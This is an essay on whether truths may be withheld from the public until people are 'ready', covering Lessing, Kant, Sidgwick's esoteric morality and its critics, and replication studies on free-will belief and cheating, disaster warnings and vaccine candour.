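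Suppose the people of a village always keep promises sworn on what they believe is a saint's finger bone, and a visiting doctor can see that the bone came from a pig. The prejudice is that the bone has power, and the truth bound up with it is that people should keep their promises. If the doctor thinks the villagers would give up both beliefs together, Mendelssohn would have him say nothing about the bone, but not vouch for it. In terms of the Academy's question, Mendelssohn would sometimes leave people in an error they already hold, but he would not let anyone teach them a new one.

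Mendelssohn admitted that this advice had long sheltered hypocrites, and he blamed it for centuries of barbarism and superstition. He still thought it was possible, though difficult, to find the line between using the advice and abusing it. He doesn't say where the line is, so a bishop who lives off pilgrims to the bone could cite him to justify withholding the truth, just as the doctor could.

Mendelssohn and his colleagues had debated such questions in the Wednesday Society, a closed Berlin club of officials, clergymen and writers who kept their discussions secret. The physician J. K. W. Möhsen lectured there on what the members should do to enlighten their fellow citizens. Mendelssohn's written contribution to the debate was bolder than his essay. He asked for examples of enlightenment or free expression doing real harm to the public. He also asked whether, if wise people did have to spare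 some prejudices, the law should set the limits or leave them to each person's judgement. He wrote that the Montgolfier brothers' new balloons might well cause great upheavals, but he didn't think this was a reason to hold back progress.

Secrecy let an official say things in the club that he couldn't say in his office, and he heard objections, unlike Godwin's silent reformer in Portugal. But the members discussed what farmers and labourers could bear to hear when there were none in the room, who might have told them that the village had known about the bone for years.

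### Lessing's schoolbook

The playwright and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing made the most attractive case for pacing the truth in *The Education of the Human Race*, published in full in 1780. He compares revelation to schooling, in which God teaches people in an order they can follow and tells them sooner what their own reason would eventually have reached. The Old Testament is a first schoolbook, which offered the Israelites rewards and punishments in this life and left out the immortality of the soul because they weren't ready for it. The New Testament, which teaches immortality, is the next. Lessing expected people to outgrow that book too, and to do what is right simply because it is right.

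Lessing also says that a schoolbook may leave out what its pupils can't yet manage, but mustn't contain anything that blocks their way to it. By this rule, an arithmetic book for six-year-olds can leave out negative numbers, but it shouldn't say that nobody can take five from three. He adds that keeping pupils on a book they have outgrown harms them, because they start looking for hidden meanings in it.

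The rule matters most when pupils find out what their teacher left out. Lessing compares the Israelites in Babylon to a child sent abroad, who sees that other children know more than he does and asks why nobody taught him the same things at home. He goes back to his old schoolbook, meaning to blame it, and finds that he was at fault, because the book had pointed the right way all along. A citizen of Plato's ideal city who went back to the story of the metals would find only that the founders had made it up.

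Lessing compares humanity to pupils taught by God, who knows the whole course and what each of them can take in. The comparison is much less reassuring when the teacher is a government or a church. Rulers lack even the experience a schoolteacher gains from earlier classes, because they have never taken another human race through the same lessons.

Lessing describes Christian scripture as a schoolbook for a certain age. He advises an abler pupil who has reached the last page, and begins to see beyond it, not to let his slower classmates notice. While they catch up, he should reread the book in case he has missed something. This is sensible up to a point, since someone who thinks he has outgrown a doctrine may have misunderstood it. But Lessing published both the description and the advice in a book that the slower classmates could also read if they knew German.

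### Waiting until people are fit for freedom

In a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Immanuel Kant said he disliked hearing even clever men claim that a people, or a landowner's serfs, were "not ripe" for freedom, or that mankind in general wasn't ripe for freedom of belief. He objected that people become fit for freedom only by trying to use it, which they can't do unless they are free. If rulers wait for their subjects to ripen, freedom will never come. Kant accepted that the first attempts would be clumsy, and that people would face more hardship and danger than when others commanded and looked after them.

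The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made the same argument in his essay on Milton (1825). Many politicians, he wrote, thought it self-evident that no people should be free "till they are fit to use their freedom". He compared them to the fool who resolved not to go into the water until he had learned to swim. He also described a prisoner who leaves a dark cell and can't bear the daylight, and argued that the cure is to let his eyes get used to the sun, not to send him back. Macaulay was confident that a newly freed nation would learn to reason within a few years, but this was a forecast, as was the opposing fear of years of bloodshed.

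Both men were writing about freedom, and their argument applies to truths only when people need practice to handle them well. Judging between rival religious claims takes practice, which someone who has only ever heard one doctrine can't get. The argument doesn't apply to knowing how to open a gun safe, because letting everyone in town practise would not make the burglars any more responsible.

The story about the fool also does not rule out going slowly. A good swimming teacher gets a child into the water on the first day, but starts at the shallow end. D'Alembert's advice to open one finger at a time was similar, because people would be using each truth while they waited for the next. Macaulay's argument defeats only a plan in which people hear nothing until they have somehow become good at judging what they hear.

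Kant also accepted that circumstances might force rulers to put freedom off, even for a very long time, but he objected when they made it a principle that their subjects were unfit for freedom and always would be. Frederick the Great came close to holding that people would always be unfit for the truth.

### When people lack the understanding

Someone who says that a society isn't ready may mean that people don't understand enough, that nobody has built a countermeasure, or that no institution could enforce the necessary rules. They should be able to say in advance what would count as readiness, and other people should be able to tell when that condition has been met. It also has to be possible to meet the condition while the truth is still hidden, because otherwise the wait will never end.

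Understanding works well as a condition for introducing new material in a classroom. A teacher can announce that she will introduce negative numbers once the class can subtract reliably, and she can test whether they can. The children can practise subtraction for months without hearing about negative numbers. The school comparison is persuasive because this is so easy, but it is easy only because arithmetic comes in steps that the teacher already knows.

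The case of the villagers and their bone is harder. The doctor might decide to tell them the truth about it once they would keep their promises without it. That condition is clear enough, but he can't observe it directly while they all believe in the bone. He could check whether they keep promises they haven't sworn on it, or visit a village that lost its relic in a fire. Even this indirect evidence is better than his impression of how simple the villagers are.

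People can do some of the preparation before they learn the truth. Those who keep their promises because of a relic can learn other reasons to keep them while the relic stays in the church. But they can't learn to judge relics if nobody may question one in front of them, so Kant's objection applies fully to that part of the preparation.

In a letter of January 1770, Frederick supposed that eight-tenths of a nation were too busy earning a living to read, and that another tenth didn't study because they were frivolous, debauched or inept. The numbers were guesses, but a government can count readers, and it can teach people to read without first deciding which religious truths to publish. To make this a readiness condition, Frederick would have had to say how many readers were enough.

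Understanding is the wrong condition for a gun safe, because educating the public won't make the method safe to print.

### When there is no countermeasure

The new latch for the gun safe is a condition that people can state in advance and check. The maker can also design it while the method stays secret from the public, much as software companies prepare patches, but only if the engineer tells the maker about the method. If she tells nobody, she will be waiting for a latch that never arrives.

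A countermeasure can also make up for a lack of understanding. A parent may not want a three-year-old to know which cupboard the medicines are in. The child won't understand dosage for years, but the parent can fit a lock this afternoon, and then it hardly matters if the child finds out.

It is less obvious what would count as a countermeasure to an unsettling truth about religion. In another letter to Frederick, D'Alembert advised against aiming a cannon at the house where the believers live, because they would shoot from the windows. He thought it better to build a more comfortable house next door and let people move in gradually. In the village, this might mean introducing written contracts. Once people rely on contracts for their most important agreements, fewer of their promises depend on the bone, and the doctor can see how many people have switched.

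But a village may use both for generations. Unless the doctor said beforehand how many contracts were enough, he would be no better placed than someone waiting for the villagers to grow up.

### When no institution can enforce a rule

Someone might withhold a dangerous truth until there is a court, an inspectorate or a police force that can deal with the consequences of disclosing it. Similarly, a parent might let a child use a kitchen knife only when an adult is there to enforce the rules. This avoids Macaulay's objection, because the child can practise under supervision.

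It is easy to require that a law be in force and that a certain number of inspectors be at work, and anyone can check both. It is harder to tell whether the inspectors are any good, and people may not find out until somebody breaks the law.

The greater difficulty is getting the law passed while the truth is still a secret. Suppose the engineer wants parliament to ban the sale of a cheap tool that opens the safe. The members will ask why, and if she answers in an open debate, the burglars will hear about the tool before the ban takes effect. She could show the evidence to a small committee in private, but then the other members would have to vote for the ban without seeing the evidence. She would do better with a law she can justify without revealing her secret, such as one requiring every gun safe to pass a stricter test.

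With religion, the fear is often that believers and doubters will fight. A state that can protect both sides is ready in that respect, and it can reach that point before anyone publishes the doubts. Frederick's Prussia already sheltered people of several faiths and writers whom France had persecuted. Frederick still thought the people needed their fables, so stronger courts would probably not have changed his mind.

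## Keeping moral truths from the public

Esoteric morality is the view that a person may rightly teach a moral truth to some people and keep it from others. The doctor who said nothing about the pig's bone was hiding a fact about the bone, not a moral truth. He was protecting the villagers' morals, and he never doubted that people should keep their promises. But suppose he had known that breaking a promise is sometimes right, and that promises in the village would become worthless if everybody knew when. Esoteric morality would allow him to tell some people this and keep it from the rest.

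The best-known defender of keeping moral truths from the public is the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act was the one that produced the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone. He concluded that utilitarians might have to keep part of their theory secret.

People who argue about keeping moral truths from the public often conflate three claims. The first is that a moral theory could be true even if it would be wrong to teach it. The second is that someone who knows the theory is permitted to act on it secretly while everyone else follows the ordinary rules. The third and boldest is that the few who know it are permitted to manage what everyone else believes. An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

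### The examiner's extra mark

Suppose a nursing student fails her last exam, on hospital administration, by one mark. The examiner has watched her look after patients for a year and is sure she will be an excellent nurse, so he adds the mark and tells nobody. A hospital gets a good nurse, and nobody loses a place, because any number of candidates can pass.

If the examining board announced that examiners could add marks for candidates they felt sure about, the permission would cover many people, including examiners' friends' children. Failed candidates would start to lobby, and hospitals would stop trusting the certificate. The secret breach did some good because everyone else was keeping the rule, but public permission to break it would undermine that compliance.

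Whether the breach is justified depends on how likely it is to be discovered. Suppose adding the mark does 1 unit of good, a trusted certificate is worth 1,000, and discovery would destroy that trust completely. Adding the mark then does more good than harm, on average, only if the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand. An examiner who estimates the chance at one in two thousand will add the mark, but if it is really three in two thousand, he shouldn't. Hardly anyone can judge such small chances that precisely, especially an examiner who wants the student to pass.

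### Sidgwick's argument

Some exceptions to a moral rule can be made public. Sidgwick's example is a voter who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian objects to lies because they mislead the listener and weaken people's trust in one another. Here, misleading the questioner does good, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so the exception is just a more complicated rule, which a government could publish. Similarly, an examining board could publish a rule giving an extra mark to any candidate who has just lost a parent and can produce the death certificate.

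Other acts do good only while they are rare. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but that is no reason to stop a single traveller from crossing. A utilitarian would think it the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children. Yet few people condemn anyone for staying celibate, because they expect plenty of others to have children.

Sidgwick thought people would go on wanting to marry after hearing that celibacy is acceptable, but their feeling against lying would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. A liar who relies on other people's honesty therefore has to hope that they don't come to share his view. Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that they wouldn't. He expected most real doubts to concern exceptions for unusual circumstances, or for people with exceptional intellect, temperament or character. Someone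 who claims a personal exception presumably believes he is one of these people, but so do others he wouldn't trust with the same permission.

If consequences decide whether an act is right, they also decide whether it is right to give advice or teach a rule. Telling the public about an exception to a rule can do more harm than making the exception, because people to whom it doesn't apply will use it and everyone may become less willing to follow the rule. On this view, some acts are right only if hardly anyone finds out about them. Sidgwick accepted that it may be right "to do and privately recommend" something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. If someone can count on perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what he shouldn't recommend to a single friend.

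Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right. People already like to hide what they do wrong, he argued, and they would hide more if they heard this doctrine. Public disapproval can't discourage acts that nobody hears about, and concealment makes people less truthful. He concluded that the doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric". Godwin, by contrast, had wanted moralists to admit openly that their rule had an exception.

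He published this in a book of more than five hundred pages. That may have been less careless than it seems, because he notes in a footnote that people commonly think it wrong to voice disturbing religious or political opinions in public speeches, even when it is legitimate to print them in books.

Sidgwick called his conclusions paradoxical and wanted a society in which they would no longer apply. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, everyone would expect others to act on the same principles, so nobody could justify a secret exception for himself. But Sidgwick also said that a utilitarian might reasonably want "the vulgar" to keep away from the whole system, because its vague and complicated calculations would probably lead them to bad results. People who keep away from a system seem unlikely ever to become enlightened enough to use it. Kant had made much the same complaint about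 people who wanted serfs to become ready for freedom before anyone freed them.

### Can a theory be true if nobody should believe it?

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, reviews philosophers' reasons for ruling out moral theories that some people ought not to believe. The bluntest is Kurt Baier's view that "esoteric morality" is a contradiction in terms. Samuel Scheffler replied that a definition can't settle the matter. If secret principles don't count as "morality", utilitarians can call them something else, and people will still have to ask whether to act on them.

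Bernard Williams argued that people are better off not believing utilitarianism, because their not believing it is probably better if the theory is true and certainly better if it is false. Eggleston points out that this argument uses "better" in two senses. If the theory is true, not believing it is better for people's happiness, whereas if it is false, not believing it is better because they avoid a mistake.

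Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguished the theory that we ought morally to try to believe from the theory that is true or best justified. A climber halfway up a cliff may be safer if he doesn't believe the drop is 300 metres, even though it is.

To test whether morality works like this, Parfit imagines a Satan who knows which moral theory is best. Satan can't change which theory that is, but he can make belief in it have bad effects by its own standards. If utilitarianism is best, he makes its believers cause misery. If the best theory forbids deceit and injustice, he makes its believers more deceitful and unjust, whatever they intend. People would then do better to believe something else, but Satan's interference wouldn't show that the theory was wrong. Parfit adds that bad effects might well refute the theory if they came from people doing exactly what it told them to do.

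Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it implies that nobody should believe it. Williams objected that such a theory would no longer have any influence on how people think. Parfit replied that it would have had a very large influence, because people would have come to their new beliefs only by following the old theory.

Parfit's point defeats the simple argument that a theory must be false if teaching it does harm. But his point assumes that a moral theory can be true in a fairly straightforward way, regardless of what people could agree on. Parfit admitted that someone might see morality as a social product, and said it would take at least a book to decide between these views. If morality is a social product, a theory has to meet what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the publicity condition.

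Rawls imagines people choosing principles for a society in which everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else accepts them. They have to consider the effects of this shared knowledge, including whether it will help people keep cooperating. This is a stricter test than asking what would happen if everyone followed the principles, because people could all follow a principle without knowing that the others did. The examiner's permission fails this test badly. Rawls claimed only that publicity was a reasonable condition to impose, not that it followed from the meaning of "morality", and Scheffler answered that a utilitarian could simply say it didn't seem reasonable to him.

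That answer is too hasty when the principles are for courts and tax offices, because citizens who don't know their institutions' rules can't claim what they are owed under them. But Rawls was choosing a public conception of justice. A utilitarian can agree that a constitution has to be public without agreeing that every moral truth must be fit to include in one.

Eggleston thinks publicity is too much to demand of any moral theory. Common-sense morality, for example, requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so without much sacrifice. Suppose a woman can save a city only by letting a blackmailer add a drug to the water supply that will make everyone stop believing in common-sense morality. Common-sense morality still requires her to let him. Eggleston argues that the same kind of case can arise for Kant's theory. A theory can avoid such cases only if it holds that preserving belief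 in the theory matters more than anything else, including people's lives.

Eggleston admits that such cases are extremely unlikely, but his argument only requires them to be possible. They show that publicity can't be an absolute requirement. They give much less support to Sidgwick, who thought utilitarians might have to hide part of their theory in the society he lived in. David Brink, whom Eggleston quotes, holds that a theory is less plausible if it violates publicity in the actual world, but not if it does so only in imaginary cases. Brink's position is compatible with Parfit's point, because a less plausible theory may still be true.

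### Doing in secret what you couldn't defend

In the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. He thought that everyone would resist a plan as soon as they heard about it only if it threatened them all with injustice.

The examiner fails this test, and he has wronged another student who also missed by a single mark but whose examiner followed the rules. Kantians often say that you must be able to justify a principle to each person face to face, and it is hard to see how the examiner could justify his to her. A utilitarian would reply that her grievance matters only if it makes someone unhappy, and that she will never know she has one, but this reply will satisfy only people who are already utilitarians.

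Kant's test gives worse results when applied to rebellion. Eggleston notes that Kant used it to conclude that rebellion is always wrong, which would condemn an uprising against even the cruellest tyrant. Kant also recognised that passing the test doesn't make a plan just, because a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance can openly announce an unjust one.

Sidgwick also used rebellion as an example. He observed that people think rebellion is sometimes morally necessary. They also think governments should always resist it and punish the ringleaders severely if it fails, because otherwise there would be too many unjustified rebellions. So it may be best for one person to do something and for everyone else to blame him for it. But a rebel usually has to reveal himself and risk punishment, while the examiner can add his mark without doing either.

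Kant thought people could be sincere and still keep secrets, as Sylvie Loriaux explains in her introduction to *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017). But he held that someone who can't avoid answering must answer truthfully, even when a murderer asks where his friend is hiding. If the board asked the examiner directly whether he had changed any marks, Kant wouldn't let him deny it. That rule would make it hard to keep an exception secret for long.

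In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick. They accepted that there are usually strong reasons to be open about ethics. But they thought consequentialism, the view that consequences alone decide what is right, implies that some acts are right if done in secret but wrong if done openly. According to Eggleston, they argued that consequentialists could avoid this conclusion only by valuing openness above everything else.

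De Lazari-Radek and Singer criticized Brad Hooker, who holds that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Hooker had claimed that his theory ruled out esoteric morality. They answered that his rules included one about preventing disasters, and that preventing a disaster might require the kind of secrecy he rejected.

Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, insisted that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. He added that if we drop this requirement and let consequences decide when to blame and punish people, it may be right to punish someone for doing the right thing. This won't trouble a utilitarian who already agrees with Sidgwick about rebels.

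Hooker later made an argument that is harder to dismiss. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that rules should guide people's decisions and make up public morality. But if nobody should blame a person for following those rules, it is odd to insist that she acted wrongly. On Sidgwick's theory, an honest examiner who refuses to add the mark may have acted wrongly, yet it might be wrong to tell him so. A utilitarian can accept this because he separates whether an act was right from whether to blame someone for it, but he is left with a standard of right and wrong that people can't use to criticize one another.

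Hooker can also allow for disasters without a secret rule. A society could openly teach that people may deceive others when that is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who acted on this rule would hide what she was doing, but everyone would know the principle, whereas the examiner has to hide both the act and the principle.

### Managing what other people believe

Williams's most famous complaint was that Sidgwick's theory would suit a society run like a colony, where officials know the real reasons for the rules and everyone else learns a simpler story. People can't dispute the real reasons because they never hear them. Williams and the economist Amartya Sen called the theory "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a British colonial governor. The objection is that this is a bad way to treat people even if the officials are kind and the rules work well.

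Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain why keeping moral truths from the public would be bad. Pettit thinks that a person with a kindly master isn't free, because the master could interfere with him at any time. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only when something forces the people who hold it to follow the interests of those they rule. Eggleston suggests that a secret morality could meet this condition if it served everyone's common interests. But something would still have to force officials to follow that morality, and citizens can't hold officials to a principle the public has never heard of.

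Sidgwick seldom went as far as Government House utilitarianism. He mostly wrote about withholding, which leaves other people's opinions alone, as when a utilitarian thinks an act is right but keeps quiet while his neighbours condemn it. Officials who used the schools to raise children to believe something the officials thought false would be deceiving the children, as the founders of Plato's city did with the story of the metals.

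Parfit described a gentler arrangement, in which most people would make themselves believe some other moral theory because believing it had better results, then forget that they had done so. They might go on believing it even if it began to make a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, more likely. So a few people would keep the old theory, along with proof of what had happened, and do nothing unless the new beliefs became disastrous. Parfit says these people needn't live in Government House or have any special status.

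His version avoids only part of Williams's objection, because the first generation chooses its own false beliefs but their children don't. The few who remember would also have to decide when things had become bad enough to tell everyone, and nobody else could check their judgement or even know that they were making one.

A secretive elite would also find it hard to learn whether its moral theory was any good. A moral theory requires people to bear certain burdens for the sake of certain benefits, and those people know things about the burdens that nobody else does. Officials could survey people about how they were getting on, but they couldn't ask whether the sacrifices were worth it without saying what the sacrifices were for. This is Godwin's point about the silent reformer in Portugal, except that other people bear the consequences when an elite is wrong.

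An elite may also lose people's trust. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer changed his mind about how much people are obliged to give to charity and settled on roughly 10% of income. Caplan suspects that Singer still thinks utilitarianism demands more and hides this so as not to put people off. Caplan has no proof, and a campaigner could openly ask for 10% because people would ignore a higher figure. But Singer can't easily clear himself, because a utilitarian who was hiding something would also deny it.

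Singer is open about his defence of secrecy. In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him about the paper. Singer replied that *The Point of View of the Universe*, his book with de Lazari-Radek, had a chapter on the argument, and he told listeners to order a copy.

*Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) applies Sidgwick's idea to climate change. One person's emissions may be neither necessary nor sufficient to cause any harm, so one more flight does not seem wrong under a theory that judges each act by its consequences, even though many flights together do harm. In an esoteric solution, utilitarians would teach that every flight does harm and keep their doubts to themselves. But the secret would be hard to keep, because any passenger could work it out by comparing the emissions from one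 seat with the world's total. Secrecy also seems unnecessary, because a government can admit that a single flight makes almost no difference and still tax every ticket on the grounds that millions of people fly.

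## Do unsettling truths do the harm predicted of them?

Sidgwick expected people to lie more readily once they heard that a lie can be right, and Frederick the Great thought a people couldn't do without its fables. Neither man tested his prediction, but psychologists have since tested a similar one about free will. Other researchers have studied what people do when officials warn them of a danger or admit that a vaccine has drawbacks.

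### Smilansky's useful illusion

Most people think that when they did something wrong, they could have done otherwise, even with everything about them and the world the same up to that moment. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argued that nobody has this kind of free will, but that it is fortunate people believe they do. He wanted to leave the illusion alone rather than teach it, since people already have it.

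One of Smilansky's reasons is that people may feel less guilt about harm they cause if they believe they couldn't have acted otherwise. Suppose a driver glances at his phone and hits a cyclist. He feels guilty, and may drive more carefully, if he believes he could have left the phone in his pocket. But if he becomes convinced that his genes and upbringing made the glance inevitable, he may regret the cyclist's injuries only as he would regret storm damage. Smilansky also feared that people would find their achievements worthless if they saw them as the product of causes they hadn't chosen.

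His position is close to esoteric morality, but the belief he would protect isn't a moral one, so he is more like the doctor who kept quiet about the pig's bone.

The argument requires that people lack this kind of free will and that they behave worse when they learn this. Many philosophers reject the first claim or think it matters less than Smilansky does. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything he did. On their view, the driver was free because nobody forced him to look at the phone and he was able to see why he shouldn't. According to *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), this view is more common among the public than philosophers and psychologists used to assume. A driver who holds it could accept everything scientists tell him about genes and still feel guilty.

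Other philosophers expect disbelief in free will to do good. If people stopped thinking that criminals deserve to suffer, they might punish them only as much as needed to protect everyone else.

### Cheating for dollar coins

The best-known evidence for Smilansky's fear comes from *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first experiment, 30 undergraduates read one of two passages from a book by Francis Crick, a Nobel-winning scientist. In one, Crick claimed that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognize this. The other was about consciousness and didn't mention free will.

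The students then had to do 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault in the program, each answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter also asked them to solve the problems honestly and said nobody would know whether they had pressed the bar, but the computer was counting the presses. On average, students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times out of 20, and the others 9.7 times.

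A student who sat still counted as a cheat in this experiment, so the passage may have made people listless rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore designed a second experiment in which students had to do something in order to cheat. They recruited 122 students and used the data from 119. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which argued against free will, supported it or dealt with neutral subjects such as sugar cane. They then tried 15 practice problems for an American graduate admissions test, at a dollar for each correct answer.

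The experimenter then pretended to remember a meeting and told the students to mark their own work, take their pay from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answers. She marked the work of two other groups herself, so they had no chance to cheat. One of these groups had also read the statements against free will, which let the researchers check whether the statements simply made people better at the problems.

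Students who read the statements against free will and then paid themselves took more money than anyone else. The difference was about 0.84 standard deviations by a later calculation, which is large for a psychology experiment. But Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group had taken in total, so they couldn't rule out that one or two people in each group had taken all the extra coins. Statements supporting free will made no detectable difference to how much students took.

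The result looks weaker in a version of the paper with corrected statistics for this experiment. In the published version, differences as large as those among the five conditions would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the conditions had no effect. Vohs and Schooler's corrected figure is 6.8%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A narrower comparison, of students who paid themselves after reading material against free will with everyone else, is still significant at the 1% level. The corrected figures are consistent with an analysis that counts each self-paying group once instead of counting every student in it, which would be correct because the researchers had only one average for each group.

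Vohs and Schooler thought that if messages promoting determinism make people less ethical, finding ways of "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". They noted that the share of students who admitted using a cheat sheet in an exam rose from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, while surveys showed people coming to feel less in control of their lives, but they acknowledged that cheating could have increased for many reasons. They also warned against reading too much into experiments on minor cheating, and said that believing in determinism might make people more compassionate towards the mentally ill.

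### The result that other researchers couldn't repeat

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, tried to repeat these findings in five online studies of Americans, with between 162 and 982 participants each. They first had to make people doubt free will, which proved surprisingly hard. The statements had no detectable effect on belief in free will in the first study, and Crick's passage had none in the second and third. Only the two largest studies, which both used the statements, lowered belief, and not by much. In one of them, people who read the statements against free will rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 73 out of 100, compared with 83 for those who read neutral ones.

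Three of the five studies gave participants a chance to cheat by having them attempt 15 problems on paper, see the answers, and report their own scores. If doubting free will makes people cheat, those who read statements against it should have claimed higher scores. They claimed slightly lower scores in all three studies (9.5 versus 10.3, 9.8 versus 10.1, and 9.9 versus 10.1), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The last result matters most because that study had 982 participants and the statements did weaken belief in free will.

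But the temptation was weaker than in the original experiment. Vohs and Schooler's students could take a dollar for every false claim. Nadelhoffer and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3 and promised a $10 bonus to the ten highest scorers, so with about a thousand participants, someone with an ordinary score had little to gain by adding two or three marks. The researchers also didn't mark any group's work themselves, so it is impossible to tell how much people cheated. If hardly anyone did, the study had little chance of detecting an effect.

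Genschow and colleagues gathered 145 experiments that had tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler co-wrote the review, so it can't be dismissed as the work of rivals. On average, material against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. These effects are small, but they held up in the unpublished experiments alone.

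After correcting for publication bias, Genschow and colleagues estimated that reading arguments against free will had no effect on antisocial behaviour. Before the correction, 23 experiments together suggested that it made people behave worse, by 0.33 standard deviations. But the large effects came from small experiments, while the large experiments tended to find none. This pattern appears when researchers publish small studies that find an effect and leave the others unpublished.

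Only eight of the experiments measured cheating. Their average effect was 0.39 standard deviations before correction, with a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.91, and zero afterwards. The researchers warn that the correction is unreliable with so few experiments. Most of the cheating results from experiments that clearly changed people's beliefs came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper. So the review gives no good reason to think that doubts about free will make people cheat, but it can't rule out the possibility.

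The optimistic prediction, that doubting free will would make people more lenient, was not supported either. Nine experiments measured how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers, and after correction there was no sign of such an effect. In a separate study described by Genschow and colleagues, professional judges who read a text against free will came to believe in it less but went on judging as before. Another replication, *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, tested a much smaller behaviour, slowing down after a mistake. Crick's passage lowered belief about as much as it had in the original study, but people slowed down just as much.

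### What an hour in a laboratory can't show

Smilansky could reply that none of these people stopped believing in free will. Someone who rates their agreement at 73 out of 100 still believes in it, and Genschow and colleagues found that the effect on belief was already weaker by the end of the session. Smilansky worried about people who had given up the belief for good, and we can learn little about them from an experiment that causes slight doubt for half an hour.

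We can infer even less from this evidence about a society in which nearly everyone has given up belief in free will. Children there would grow up hearing that nobody could have done otherwise. A boy who stole might hear that excuse from his father and his teacher, and he would have less reason to feel ashamed. But people would also have decades to find other reasons for honesty, as the villagers might have done with written contracts. A student who reads Crick before doing a sum has no time to be shaped by that excuse or to find other reasons to be honest.

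Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who already differ in what they believe. *Free to be Healthy?* reports that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to have healthier habits. But someone who succeeds in quitting smoking may come to believe in free will as a result. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also cite Crone and Levy (2018), who found no link between people's existing beliefs about free will and how morally they behave.

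It is also hard to tell which belief affects behavior. Genschow and colleagues found that material against free will also weakens belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* reports that belief in dualism is the better predictor of helpfulness. If people become less helpful when they stop believing in dualism, keeping quiet about free will won't prevent it.

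These limits would apply even if every replication had succeeded. A few extra dollar coins wouldn't have justified hiding a truth about human beings from everyone for centuries. If Smilansky is right that nobody has the kind of free will people imagine, the illusion also does harm, because some prisoners are serving longer sentences due to a mistake about what they deserve. Someone who wants to leave that mistake uncorrected should have better evidence that the truth would do harm than the fact that experiments haven't ruled it out.

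Silence also seems unnecessary for now. Scientists have been saying in bestselling books and newspapers for decades that free will is an illusion, and most people still believe in it. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that fears of moral decline are probably misplaced because the belief is so hard to change. That is a reason to worry less about more popular articles, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if scientists persuaded everyone.

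### Do people panic when they hear of a danger?

Officials who keep quiet about a danger often say they want to avoid panic. A mayor might not announce a chemical leak, for example, for fear that people would trample one another or block the roads. This prediction is about the next few hours, so it is much easier to check than Smilansky's.

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that panic is rare. In *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies in which people in a crowd had feared for their lives. The survivors described far more helping than selfishness, and those who came to feel united with the others were especially likely to help strangers. The sample is small, and anyone who behaved selfishly had a reason not to say so. The survivors had also discovered the danger for themselves, so the study doesn't show how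 people react when an official announces one.

In *The social psychology of public response to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident*, Mileti and Peek (2000) drew on decades of research into earlier warnings and concluded that the public doesn't panic when it hears an official warning. People are more likely to doubt the warning at first, and to ring a relative or look out of the window before acting. The exceptions are situations where people can see that they are in immediate danger and that the way out is closing, such as a fire in a crowded room with one door.

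The mayor therefore has more reason to worry that people will stay at home than that they will stampede. Delaying the warning makes this worse, because it uses up the time they need to check it and pack the car. She may have a better case for waiting an hour if the only road out crosses a narrow bridge that the police are still clearing. A clear bridge is a readiness condition that other people can check.

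People can stay calm and still do the wrong thing, such as driving towards a leak to fetch a child from school. The remedy is a more detailed warning that tells parents where the school is taking the children.

### Admitting that a vaccine has drawbacks

Health officials have a harder choice, because candour can put people off something that would protect them. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, tested this on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They randomly assigned people to read descriptions of a vaccine, some of which were vague and reassuring, while others stated clearly either what was good about it or what was bad. They then asked people whether they would have the vaccine and how much they trusted the health authorities.

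People who read a clear account of the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to have it, but they trusted the authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it left them less trusting and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. So an official with a good vaccine gains nothing by being vague, but the decision is harder when the vaccine has real drawbacks.

For that case, the experiment gives some support both to the official who wants to leave the drawbacks out and to the one who wants to include them. Mentioning drawbacks puts some people off, but people also notice candour and think better of whoever showed it. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and someone who hesitates when answering a questionnaire may still turn up when the doctor rings.

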